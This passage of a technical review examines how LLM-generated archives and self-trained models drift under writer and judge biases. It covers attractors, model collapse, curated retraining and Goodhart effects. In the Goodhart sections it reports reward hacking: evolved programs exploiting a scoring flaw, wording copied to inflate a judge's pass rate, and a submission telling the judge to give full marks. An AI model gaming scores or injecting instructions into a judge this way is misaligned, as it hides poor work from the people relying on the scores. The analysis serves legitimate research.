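Subtracting this from the fitted line gives final − *A* = *s* × (initial − *A*). A chain therefore keeps a share *s* of the initial distance from the attractor and removes the rest. The share removed, 1 − *s*, is the attractor's strength. Further chains would keep closing the gap as long as *s* lies between −1 and 1.

For example, an intercept of 240 words and a slope of 0.4 put the attractor at 240/0.6 = 400 words, with a strength of 0.6. After 50 rewrites, a 200-word story would grow to 320 words and a 600-word story would shrink to 480. After 100, they would be 368 and 432 words long.

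The strength describes a whole chain, so it can't be used as *r* in the earlier model, where each rewrite returns a trait a share *r* of the way to a fixed value. If *r* is constant, the slope after 50 rewrites is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, and a strength of 0.6 corresponds to a return of only 1.8% per rewrite. At that rate, with the biased judge from the worked example, a trait could settle more than 5 standard deviations from the fixed value. A return of 10% gives a strength of 0.995, and one of 50% gives almost exactly 1. These two strengths are nearly impossible to tell apart after 50 rewrites, although the judge could hold the trait nine times as far from the fixed value in the first case. Fitting the line after a few rewrites would give a more useful estimate for archives.

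Perez and colleagues found slopes that imply an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and trait. As a check, they estimated the attractors from the first 10 steps and compared these predictions with the texts at step 50. Judged by eye, the two matched reasonably well. Attractors were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other traits and quickly fell to near zero.

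Whether texts became shorter or longer depended on the model. In some cases, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. The effect of a single rewrite was often a poor predictor of the effect of many. With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

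A straight-line fit can also hide clusters in the results. For the two Llama models, positivity ended up in two clusters, so a single estimated attractor may fall between them, where there are few texts. The models tested are also older, and attractors measured on one model may not apply to its successor. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after training them to follow instructions, the attractor for length was lower afterward and the one for difficulty was higher.

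Open-ended instructions strengthened the attractors in the telephone game, while requests for exploration produced the most variety in the neutral chains of programs. These results are compatible, because one trait can have a strong attractor while everything else varies widely. A model told to write something new each time can produce 300 different stories that are all about 400 words long, whatever story the chain started from. A model told to make small changes may stay close to a 900-word original. So a prompt that makes an archive more varied could also bring its average length closer to the length the model usually writes.

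Many archives show the writer several items at once, unlike a single chain. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, simulated groups of ten agents that wrote new stories from those of their neighbors. The stories became more alike over ten generations, fastest when every agent saw every other agent's story. Telling the agents to make their stories as different as possible prevented this convergence. When half the agents were told to be creative and half to be uncreative, the group behaved more like an all-creative group than like an average of all-creative and all-uncreative groups. These results are preliminary, with five simulations per condition.

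Using several writers with different attractors may not average out their biases either. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes simulations by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with different biases shared one chain, and the stronger biases came to dominate. For example, suppose each variant is equally likely to come from either of two writers. One moves a story's length 20% of the way to 300 words, and the other moves it 5% of the way to 600. The average length settles at (0.20 × 300 + 0.05 × 600)/0.25 = 360 words, well below the midpoint of 450.

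### Loops of images and captions

The same kind of convergence appears when one model draws an image, another describes it, and the description becomes the prompt for the next image. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau reported in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026 that such loops settled on 12 common visual motifs. According to Gurkan and colleagues' summary of the study, this held across 700 runs and seven settings of the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, so more randomness evidently didn't prevent the convergence.

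Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, ran a similar loop on pictures of people. The people in the images tended to become younger and, in images of emotions, more female-presenting. The describing model had instructions to focus on the person's activity or emotion, ignore other aspects, and use at most 50 to 60 words. If a description leaves out the person's age, the image model has to supply one, and the age it usually generates can replace the one in the previous image.

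A loop like this loses much more information per step than one in which the model sees the full text of a parent story. The 12 motifs are good evidence that repeated generation can have attractors, but a text archive would probably drift more slowly. An archive that passes on only a short summary of each parent would resemble the image loop more closely.

### Promptbreeder and ELM

Promptbreeder and ELM select variants by measured fitness, so a language model's tendencies enter mainly through the variants it writes. If those tendencies don't affect performance, the details of the replacement rule determine how easily they accumulate.

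Promptbreeder does little to filter out changes that leave accuracy the same. It adds the mutated copy of a winner to the population before testing it. Equally accurate prompts then win later comparisons by chance, so their descendants change much as they would without selection. If each rewrite moves a prompt 10% of the remaining distance toward the writer's usual style, 25 successive rewrites cover 93% of the original distance. At 1.8% per rewrite, they cover 37%. Promptbreeder's best prompts varied widely in length, so any such pull did not force all its runs into the same style.

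ELM is stricter, because a new program has to beat the elite to enter an occupied cell. If the model tidies up some code without changing the robot, the new program lands in the same cell with the same score, and the archive rejects it. A stylistic change can enter only together with a faster robot or one that fills an empty cell, but a million evaluations still leave many opportunities for that.

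In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of model to write the variants can affect a search with measured fitness. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes and writing prompts, with the same starting populations, selection rule and scoring. Models that were about equally good at solving a task in one try often took the search in very different directions.

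Their results also suggest that convergence can be useful. The best writers made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed the search to a promising region, while weaker ones kept searching widely and improved less. The average novelty of a writer's proposals didn't predict its final performance. But all eight tasks had measurable goals, and an open-ended archive that narrows in this way may lose the variety it is meant to collect.

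### When the judge and the writer both have a bias

In a judged archive, the writing model and the judge can both cause drift, and familiarity bias may make them push in the same direction. A model's repeated edits may move text toward forms it often produces, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favor text that is more predictable to them. If one model both writes and judges, as GPT-4 did in QDAIF's poetry runs, the forms it often writes are probably also more predictable to it.

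The model writing the variants and the judge can push length in opposite directions, even within a model family. Llama 3 8B shortened texts in some of the telephone games, while Llama 3.3-70B had the strongest preference for padded answers in Soumik's test. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ, but it shows why a judge's bias alone can't predict the direction of drift.

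The earlier model with a fixed pull illustrates the combinations. Suppose each rewrite moves the trait 5% of the way to the writer's preferred value, and the judge's bias produces the same selection differential as before, 0.099 standard deviations. The archive starts at zero, and all values in the table are in standard deviations.

| Writer's preferred value | Change in the first generation | Where the trait stops | Where it stops if selection is random |
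|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +0.24 | +4.9 | +3 |
| 0 | +0.09 | +1.9 | 0 |
| −1.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| −3 | −0.06 | −1.1 | −3 |

When the writer's preferred value is +3, the writer causes most of the drift. At −1.9, the average doesn't move, although both models are biased. At −3, the trait declines even though the judge favors it, and replacing this judge with an unbiased one would make the decline larger.

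To separate the two effects, a control run keeps the same writer, prompts, starting archive and number of survivors, but replaces the judge's verdicts with random choices. Sustained drift in the control comes from the writer, and the difference between the two runs, 1.9 standard deviations in every row of the table, comes from the judge. Testing the writer with a chain that accepts every variant takes less compute, but it omits the archive's rules for choosing parents and examples.

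One pair of runs may not be enough. After 50 generations with 100 candidates and 20 parents, the expected difference is about 1.7 standard deviations, while random drift gives it a standard error of about 0.9. Five runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.4.

The difference also includes any legitimate selection for quality, so isolating the bias would still require the regression described earlier.

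The effects also may not add up as neatly as in the table. If the writer produces little variation in a trait, the judge has less to select from. Selection might also push a writer out of a region where it would otherwise stay, a possibility that Gurkan and colleagues leave open. Without a judge, the archive will probably contain weaker stories, which the writer may edit differently from good ones. To check for this, an experimenter could have the writer also rewrite a random sample of the candidates that the judge rejected, and compare the average change in the trait with the change in the control run.

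## Comparison with model collapse

Drift in an archive resembles *model collapse*, which can happen when developers train each new version of a model on the previous version's output. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which rare cases disappeared from the model's output first, its range narrowed, and quality then declined. Researchers use the term for several related effects and have not agreed on a formal definition.

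### How chance removes rare cases

Suppose a model writes 100 stories, and each has a 1% chance of being a ghost story. The next model learns to write each genre exactly as often as it appears in those 100 stories. The probability that they include no ghost story is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one will write a ghost story. After ten generations, the genre has disappeared in about 84% of cases.

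Common genres last longer, but chance can remove them in the same way. One measure of variety is the probability that two randomly chosen stories differ in genre. With 100 stories per generation, this probability falls by an average of 1% per generation, or about 39% over 50 generations. The variance in story length shrinks at the same rate if each new model fits a normal distribution to the lengths of 100 stories by maximum likelihood, the usual method, because the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. The average length also changes, typically by about 0.6 of the original standard deviation over 50 generations, but it is as likely to fall as to rise.

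In this example, each model learns only from the latest stories. Liu and Han cite a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the old data and adding to it. If each model learned from all the stories so far, the second batch would make up half of the data when it was added, the third batch a third, and so on, so each batch would reduce variety less than the one before. The average loss from each batch is 1% times the square of its share, which gives 0.25%, 0.11%, 0.06% and so on. Even with infinitely many batches, the total loss would be only about 0.6%.

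Keeping old items protects less against a judge's bias than against model collapse, because a biased batch moves the average in proportion to its share of the data, not the square of that share. The average keeps moving, but more and more slowly, as in the earlier calculation for entry filters.

### When the models stay frozen

In QDAIF, OMNI-EPIC and QD-Rec, the language models' weights don't change during the search, so the writer can still produce a genre that is missing from the archive. If the writer turns one story in a thousand into a ghost story and writes 100 stories per generation, a new ghost story appears about every ten generations. The genre remains missing only if the judge keeps rejecting it or the writer hardly ever produces it. A writer can have a narrow range without model collapse, as the neutral chains of program edits showed.

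Sampling error still affects such an archive, because only some items become parents. But in the worked example, the judge's bias moved the average much further than chance did over 50 generations, so the ghost-story example is a poor model of an archive. Retraining on selected output is a closer match.

### Retraining on curated output

Users of the image generator Midjourney see four images for each request and can ask for a larger version of one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the images they chose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when each new model trains only on images chosen this way.

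In their setup, the current model generates *K* candidates. A curator picks one, choosing candidate *x* with a probability proportional to exp(*u*(*x*)), where *u* is the candidate's reward. The next model trains on many such picks. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The reward function never changes.
- The reward has a maximum, and the first model sometimes produces items at or very near it.
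- Each new model reproduces the distribution of the chosen items exactly, so there is no sampling error.

Under these assumptions, the average of exp(*u*) rises in every round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Var(exp(*u*)) / exp(*u*ₘₐₓ)

where *u*ₘₐₓ is the maximum reward. The average approaches its maximum, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. If the first model has a positive probability of producing items with the maximum reward, the models end up producing only those items, in the same proportions as the first model did. So variety disappears here too, but the cause is selection.

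The Price equation gives the same result. When *K* is large, an item's fitness is exp(*u*) divided by the average of exp(*u*). If copying is perfect and the trait is exp(*u*), the covariance of fitness and trait is the variance of exp(*u*) divided by its average. This covariance is at least as large as the bound above, because the average can't exceed the maximum.

A small preference can produce a large effect over many rounds. Suppose half of a model's stories are ornate and half are plain, and ornate ones get 0.1 more reward. With many candidates per choice, each round multiplies the odds of an ornate story by exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105. After 50 rounds, 99.3% of the stories are ornate. With only two candidates per choice, about 93% are.

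The variance vanishes only because the reward has a maximum. Suppose instead that a trait follows a normal distribution with no upper limit, and that each standard deviation adds 0.1 to the reward. With many candidates, the trait's average then rises by 0.1 standard deviations per round, and its spread stays the same. This rise is almost the same as the selection differential of 0.099 in the worked example for archives.

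Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theorem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images, and the simulated curator kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. That confidence depended partly on the class, and the class proportions grew increasingly unequal. A judge whose instructions don't mention length can favor long stories in the same indirect way.

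*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a second group of curators who follow a different reward. The intended reward keeps rising if the two rewards are positively correlated in the model's current output. If the correlation is negative, the intended reward is no longer guaranteed to rise. The correlation can change during a run as the model's output changes. For example, curators who prefer long stories might help while longer stories tend to be better, but do harm once the extra words are mostly padding.

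### Retraining with a verifier

Some judges accept or reject items instead of ranking them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze this case for linear regression, where the model estimates a set of coefficients from data. Their verifier has three properties:

- Its *center* is the set of coefficients it believes to be correct.
- Its *bias* is the distance between the center and the true coefficients.
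- Its *selectivity* describes how close a data point must be to the center's prediction for the verifier to accept it.

The same process works with a single number. Suppose a model has to learn the average length of a kind of story, and the true average is 400 words. It estimates 300 from a few real examples, then generates many lengths around that estimate with a standard deviation of 100 words. The verifier accepts any length within 100 words of its center, which is 420 words, so its bias is 20 words. The average of the accepted lengths becomes the next estimate.

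The estimate rises to 387 words after one round, 411 after two and 417 after three, then continues toward 420. The error falls from 100 words to 13 and then 11, but rises again to 17 and eventually 20. At first, the verifier's value of 420 is much closer to the true length than the model's estimate is, so moving toward it reduces the error. But the accepted lengths lean toward 420 in every round while the influence of the real examples fades, so the estimate passes the true length and ends up at the verifier's value.

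Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this. A single round reduces random error but can introduce bias, and it improves the model if the reduction outweighs the bias. Over many rounds, the estimate converges on the verifier's center if the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing. A more selective verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value. Without a verifier, each round starts from the previous estimate and adds new sampling error, and nothing pulls the estimate toward any particular value.

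Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then leveled off. Its best score was 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or a decline, and retraining without a verifier severely damaged the images. They selected within each digit because digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. Selecting within each cell of a gridded archive likewise keeps outputs that are easy to generate from dominating the archive.

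Their experiment with text doesn't test a biased verifier. It selected news summaries by their overlap with summaries written by people, so the verifier had access to the right answers.

### Preferences that change with exposure

The theorems above assume that the curator's preferences stay fixed or don't respond to the model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move toward the model's current output. One list of numbers describes an item's features, another describes users' preferences, and the item's reward depends on how well the two match. After each round of retraining, the preferences move a share β of the way toward the average features of the new output.

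If the models train only on chosen output, any one item can take over, so that the models produce nothing else and users have come to prefer that item. According to the paper's summary, an initial advantage eventually leads to dominance, but the theorem is narrower. For items whose features don't overlap, it applies only if one item already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and users' preferences are already close to that item.

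The experiments start with less one-sided output, but the initial preferences are still one-sided. In one experiment, about 10% of an image generator's output initially showed airplanes, and users initially cared only about airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of its images showed airplanes. When users initially cared only about cats, cats came to dominate instead. But β was only 0.01, so the initial preference still had about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result, as it did in Ferbach and colleagues' airplane test.

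Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough real data makes the system reach a single stable result from any starting point. In their experiment, 90% of each training set consisted of real images spread evenly over ten classes, and the class proportions stayed close to even whether users first preferred airplanes or cats. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because at the sharpness of choice they used, its condition allows less than one part in ten billion of the data to be generated, and the experiment used 10%. They note that the condition is a worst case.

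A frozen judge keeps no memory of earlier inputs, but its verdicts can depend on the archive through its prompt. If the archived tasks given to OMNI-EPIC's judge for comparison become more elaborate, the kinds of tasks it judges interesting may change too. Human raters, such as the reader who rated children's books for QD-Rec, could also get used to what they are shown.

### Length growth in self-rewarding models

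*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example of answers growing longer when a model is trained on its own judgments. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. The model was then trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

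The first version of the model, trained only on starter data based on human-written examples, gave answers averaging 1,092 in length (the paper doesn't give the unit, but it is probably characters). The average rose 42% to 1,552 after one round of training on the model's own verdicts, and another 64% to 2,552 after a second round. In the earlier calculation for an archive, Llama 3.3-70B's length bias took 50 generations to lengthen stories by about 83%. One likely reason for the difference is that DPO also trains the model away from the losing answers, so its answers can become longer than the winners it learned from.

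These numbers don't show how much of the growth came from bias. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions to a baseline by growing margins, so some of the additional text may have been useful. They acknowledge that length may have affected the comparisons.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth to the judge's length bias. It describes a similar experiment with the smaller Llama 3 8B, in which the program chose the shortest of the similarly high-scoring answers as the winner. Over four rounds, the average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters. When the researchers turned this rule off for the fourth round only, the average rose from 2,064 to 2,212 characters, about 7%. This increase is much smaller than the one in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, so the speed of growth depends heavily on the model and the training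 setup.

The same model also compared pairs of its own verdicts, and the researchers used its choices to train it as a judge. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. The average score it gave answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Retraining can therefore increase a judge's bias, while a frozen judge's bias can change only if its prompt changes.

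Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the selection for length directly. They scored 16 answers to each prompt by how much the model's earlier training had raised each answer's probability, then paired the best with the worst. Without a length penalty, the best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst. After one round of training on these pairs, the model's answers averaged 2,570 characters, compared with 2,109 when a length penalty had almost removed the gap within pairs.

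None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether length would keep growing after quality stopped improving. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues expected their gains to level off too.

### Eight models sharing a pool

Retraining can also cause steady drift without a judge. Liu and Han used eight open models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to write continuations of short passages. They combined these into a pool of 2,100 texts and trained every model on the whole pool, starting from its original weights. The newly trained models then wrote the next pool. As in an archive, only text passed from one generation to the next, but there was no selection.

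When each model wrote an equal share of the pool, the 20 most common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in five generations. The remaining words became longer, and the texts often ended in chains of loosely related words. However, at least 94% of the four-word sequences in each model's output were distinct throughout, so by this measure the texts did not collapse onto a few phrases.

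All eight models drifted in nearly the same direction, and a second run with different random choices followed almost the same path. Sampling error alone, as in the ghost-story example, would have sent the two runs in different directions. The texts also became harder for an older model, GPT-2-large, to predict. Repeated generation therefore doesn't always lead to text that is easier for a given judge to predict.

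Liu and Han then let one model, Phi-2, write more of the pool. When it wrote 90%, the whole group drifted more slowly than with equal shares, and after five generations it was about two and a half generations behind. The other models didn't move any closer to Phi-2's style than they had with equal shares. A dominant writer in an archive may likewise affect the speed of drift more than its direction, but the experiment doesn't test this for frozen models.

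Whether the models became more alike depends on how the texts are represented as lists of numbers. The differences between models shrank by about four fifths under one representation but changed little under another. Measures of an archive's variety could conflict in the same way, and researchers who used only one could miss the conflict.

### Which results apply to archives

The rise in average reward doesn't depend on retraining, because the Price equation also applies when a frozen model writes new stories from chosen examples. Variance is less certain to fall in an archive, because a frozen model keeps adding variation that retraining on a shrinking range of items would remove.

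Full convergence on the judge's belief usually requires retraining the writer. A retrained model's typical length follows its training data, while a frozen writer may keep pulling stories back to its own usual length. Suppose that, in the verifier example, a rewrite also moves each accepted story 20% of the way to the writer's usual length of 300 words. The average then settles at about 389 words instead of 420. This average depends on both models, and here the writer's pull happens to bring it closer to the true value of 400.

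The growth rates from self-rewarding training and the growing bias of a judge trained on its own verdicts both depend on changes to a model's weights, so they don't apply to an archive whose models stay fixed. But an archive can include retraining, as ELM's did using measured fitness instead of a judge. If the designers of a judged archive retrained the writer on accepted items, the writer's usual length or style would start to follow the judge's choices, and the pull that limits drift would weaken.

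## Comparison with Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Drift from judge bias resembles this because an archive turns the judge's score, a measure of quality, into a target. But drift is movement in a trait, while Goodhart's law concerns the loss of whatever the measure was supposed to track, so an archive can have either one without the other.

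### The four forms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. They distinguish four forms, each of which could occur in a judged archive:

- *Regressional*: The score is the goal plus some error, so picking high scores also picks large errors. The overrated elites of a gridded archive are an example.
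- *Extremal*: Selection moves items into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among 300-word stories, the longer ones may be better because they have room for a plot. A judge that rewards length for this reason may still reward it at 3,000 words, where the extra text is padding.
- *Causal*: Someone changes a variable that goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. A designer notices that the best stories in the archive have titles and tells the writing model to add a title to every story. The scores rise and the stories stay the same.
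- *Adversarial*: Someone with other goals exploits the measure. If outsiders can submit stories and want theirs to win, one of them could add a sentence telling the judge to give full marks.

When a language model writes the variants, selection and causal intervention can be hard to distinguish. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, without changing the system's precision at identifying defects. A search could find such wording by chance and keep it, but a model that reads the judge's criticism, as in *Evolution without an Oracle*, can also add it directly.

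### Judge bias in one generation and in many

In the scoring model, the judge's score depends on both quality and a trait. Manheim and Garrabrant call this trait an "ignored additional cause". Selecting on this score makes the regressional effect worse if the extra term behaves like ordinary error. If the term has an unexpected distribution or a nonlinear effect, the result is extremal. They don't count either case as causal, because nobody intervenes on the trait.

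Within a single generation, a small bias produces an almost entirely regressional Goodhart effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that when quality and error are both normally distributed, they contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances. In the scoring model with *b* = 0.1, the variances are 1 for quality, 1 for noise and 0.01 for the bias term, so if a story scores 2 points above average, the bias contributes about 0.01 points.

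The difference appears in later generations, because offspring inherit much of the trait but usually not the luck. After 50 generations of the worked example, the bias adds 0.4 points to the average score. That does no damage by itself, but selection can carry the trait to values at which nobody has checked the judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Accumulated judge bias is regressional in each generation, and it becomes extremal if the trait moves so far that its effect on quality changes.

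*Janus* (2026) shows the extremal form in an evolutionary search for fluorescent proteins. A model trained on sequences close to the natural protein scored the candidates. As selection moved the candidates away from the training data, the model's scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. A language model is trained on a much wider range of text, which probably delays this kind of failure but also makes it hard to tell where its scores stop being reliable.

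### Rare, large errors

When errors are normally distributed, higher-scoring items are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and true value can be negatively correlated among the top scorers when very large errors are more common than very large differences in true value.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives an example without inheritance. Language-model agents worked on finding patterns in DNA, and a small test stood in for the full benchmark. In one pool of 114 attempts, choosing the attempt with the best small-test score gave worse results on the full benchmark as the number of candidates grew. One flawed attempt had the highest small-test score, and larger sets of candidates were more likely to include it. In a second pool, which had no such attempt, results improved and then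 leveled off.

In an archive, a rare error can also spread to descendants. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined searches scored by computation rather than by a judge. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one program got about five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. After the researchers rejected such programs, one search method's best result fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling. This failure is sudden, unlike the slow drift from a small bias, and computed scores don't prevent it.

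### When drift does no harm

The argument against applying Goodhart's law to accumulated judge bias is that a trait can change without making the stories or other works in an archive worse. For example, if a judge slightly prefers stories set at sea, most stories in the archive could take place on ships after 50 generations, and readers could still like them as much as they would have liked the same plots on land.

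The judge may also be as useful as before. In the worked example, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.71 in both the first and fiftieth generations, because it depends on the variances, which the example holds constant, and not on the averages. So the example doesn't meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires the relationship to collapse. Wahi similarly points out that a judge that adds the same constant to every score gets the scores wrong but ranks the items perfectly.

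If progress stalls, the correlation does fall to about 0.09. But it would fall just as far with an unbiased judge, because the stories then barely differ in quality. This may partly explain why readers' ratings stopped following the model's scores in QDAIF's top band.

The objection is weaker when the designer wants variety. A hundred good sea stories are a poor result for someone who wanted a hundred different stories, even if the individual stories haven't become worse. A judge that scores stories one at a time doesn't measure variety, so scores can rise while variety falls. Goodhart's law is a reasonable name for drift that reduces the quality or variety the designer wanted, but the term isn't needed for a harmless change of setting.

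### Where the damage begins

The same trait can be harmless early in a run and harmful later. Let *t* be the trait's distance above its best value, in standard deviations, and suppose that

true value = quality − 0.05 × *t*²

Here "quality" covers everything except the trait's own effect. The judge doesn't account for the penalty and still adds 0.1 points per standard deviation of the trait. If the archive reaches the stalled stage with the trait at its best value, each generation then raises quality by about 0.010 points and the trait by about 0.11 standard deviations.

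When the trait is at *t*, the penalty grows by 0.1*t* points per standard deviation, or about 0.011*t* per generation. Once *t* passes about 0.9, this exceeds the gain in quality and true value falls, while the judge's average score keeps rising by 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.021 points per generation.

| Generations after the stall | Trait, in standard deviations | Change in the judge's score | Change in true value |
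|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| 16 | 1.8 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 2.8 | +0.53 | −0.13 |
| 50 | 5.5 | +1.05 | −1.01 |

Where the turning point falls depends on how fast quality rises relative to the trait. With quality rising at its pre-stall rate of about 0.79 points per generation, the same calculation puts the turning point at 100 standard deviations, which no run would reach. Halving the bias doubles the distance to the turning point. Stricter selection brings the archive there sooner but doesn't change where the turning point is, because it speeds up the rise in quality and the trait equally.

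The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the archive starts with the trait 2 standard deviations below its best value, true value rises for about 26 generations, and the bias contributes to that rise for the first 18.

The example depends most on the assumption that the judge misses the penalty. If the judge instead subtracted the penalty correctly and then added its bonus, selection for the trait would stop at *t* = 1, where a further increase lowers true value by as much as it raises the bonus. True value would end up only 0.05 points below what it could have been, however long the run lasted. A small bias in an otherwise accurate judge is therefore fairly safe, and serious damage requires a judge that also fails to detect when the trait becomes harmful. Soumik's padding test can't show which kind real judges are, because it stopped at answers about 2.8 times the original length.

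### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues found curves with a similar turning point when they optimized language-model answers against a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized answers against the smaller models in two ways. *Best-of-n* picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and reinforcement learning retrains the language model to write higher-scoring answers.

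They tracked the gold score against *d*, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. True value in the turning-point example has the same form, about 0.010*g* − 0.0006*g*² after *g* generations. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the best-of-*n* curve mainly to extremal effects. They found that β shrank as the reward model grew. A larger writing model hardly changed the peak's position, though they compared only two sizes.

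However, the horizontal axes are not interchangeable. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

In the scoring model, picking the best of 5,000 stories gives a divergence of 7.5 and moves the trait by about 0.26 standard deviations. After 50 generations in the worked example, the average trait is 4 standard deviations higher. A population that differs from the original only by that shift has a divergence of 4²/2 = 8. The two divergences are nearly equal, but the trait has moved about 15 times as far in the second case.

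Further generations add no distance from an archive's starting point once the writing model's pull toward a fixed value balances the judge's bias. A writing model can also move an archive far from its starting point without selection.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves, finding that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias may leave others for the optimizer to exploit.

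*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in true value as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*. The judge that adds a constant is a counterexample, so this can't be true of every imperfect score. Wahi, drawing on 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, lists three other possible patterns, in which true value rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

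Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the data behind the reward model. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used in training and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the verdicts, and √log *M* accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak. (Plain log *M* fitted almost as well.) By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%.

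The pattern persisted in runs where random noise changed 33.6% of the verdicts. But a judge with this kind of noise still favors the better answer on average. The theory doesn't cover a judge that consistently prefers something else, so it gives no safe distance for a biased judge.

### Noise and bias in the same verifier

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares a verifier that makes random errors with one that checks the wrong thing. The verifier is a program that checks answers to grade-school math problems. For each of 512 problems, it picked one of 32 answers written by a model with 1 billion parameters. Hou either flipped some of the verifier's verdicts at random or had it check only the answer's format. The same verifiers also supplied the reward for training the model.

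| Verifier | Accuracy when it picks one of 32 answers | Accuracy after training on its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Perfect | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | Not measured on the same problems |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | Not tested |
| Format only | 21.3% | 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs |

In a single selection, noise can do as much harm as checking the wrong thing. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier with 10% of its verdicts randomly flipped will also pass about three wrong ones. A random choice among the answers that pass is right only about 27% of the time.

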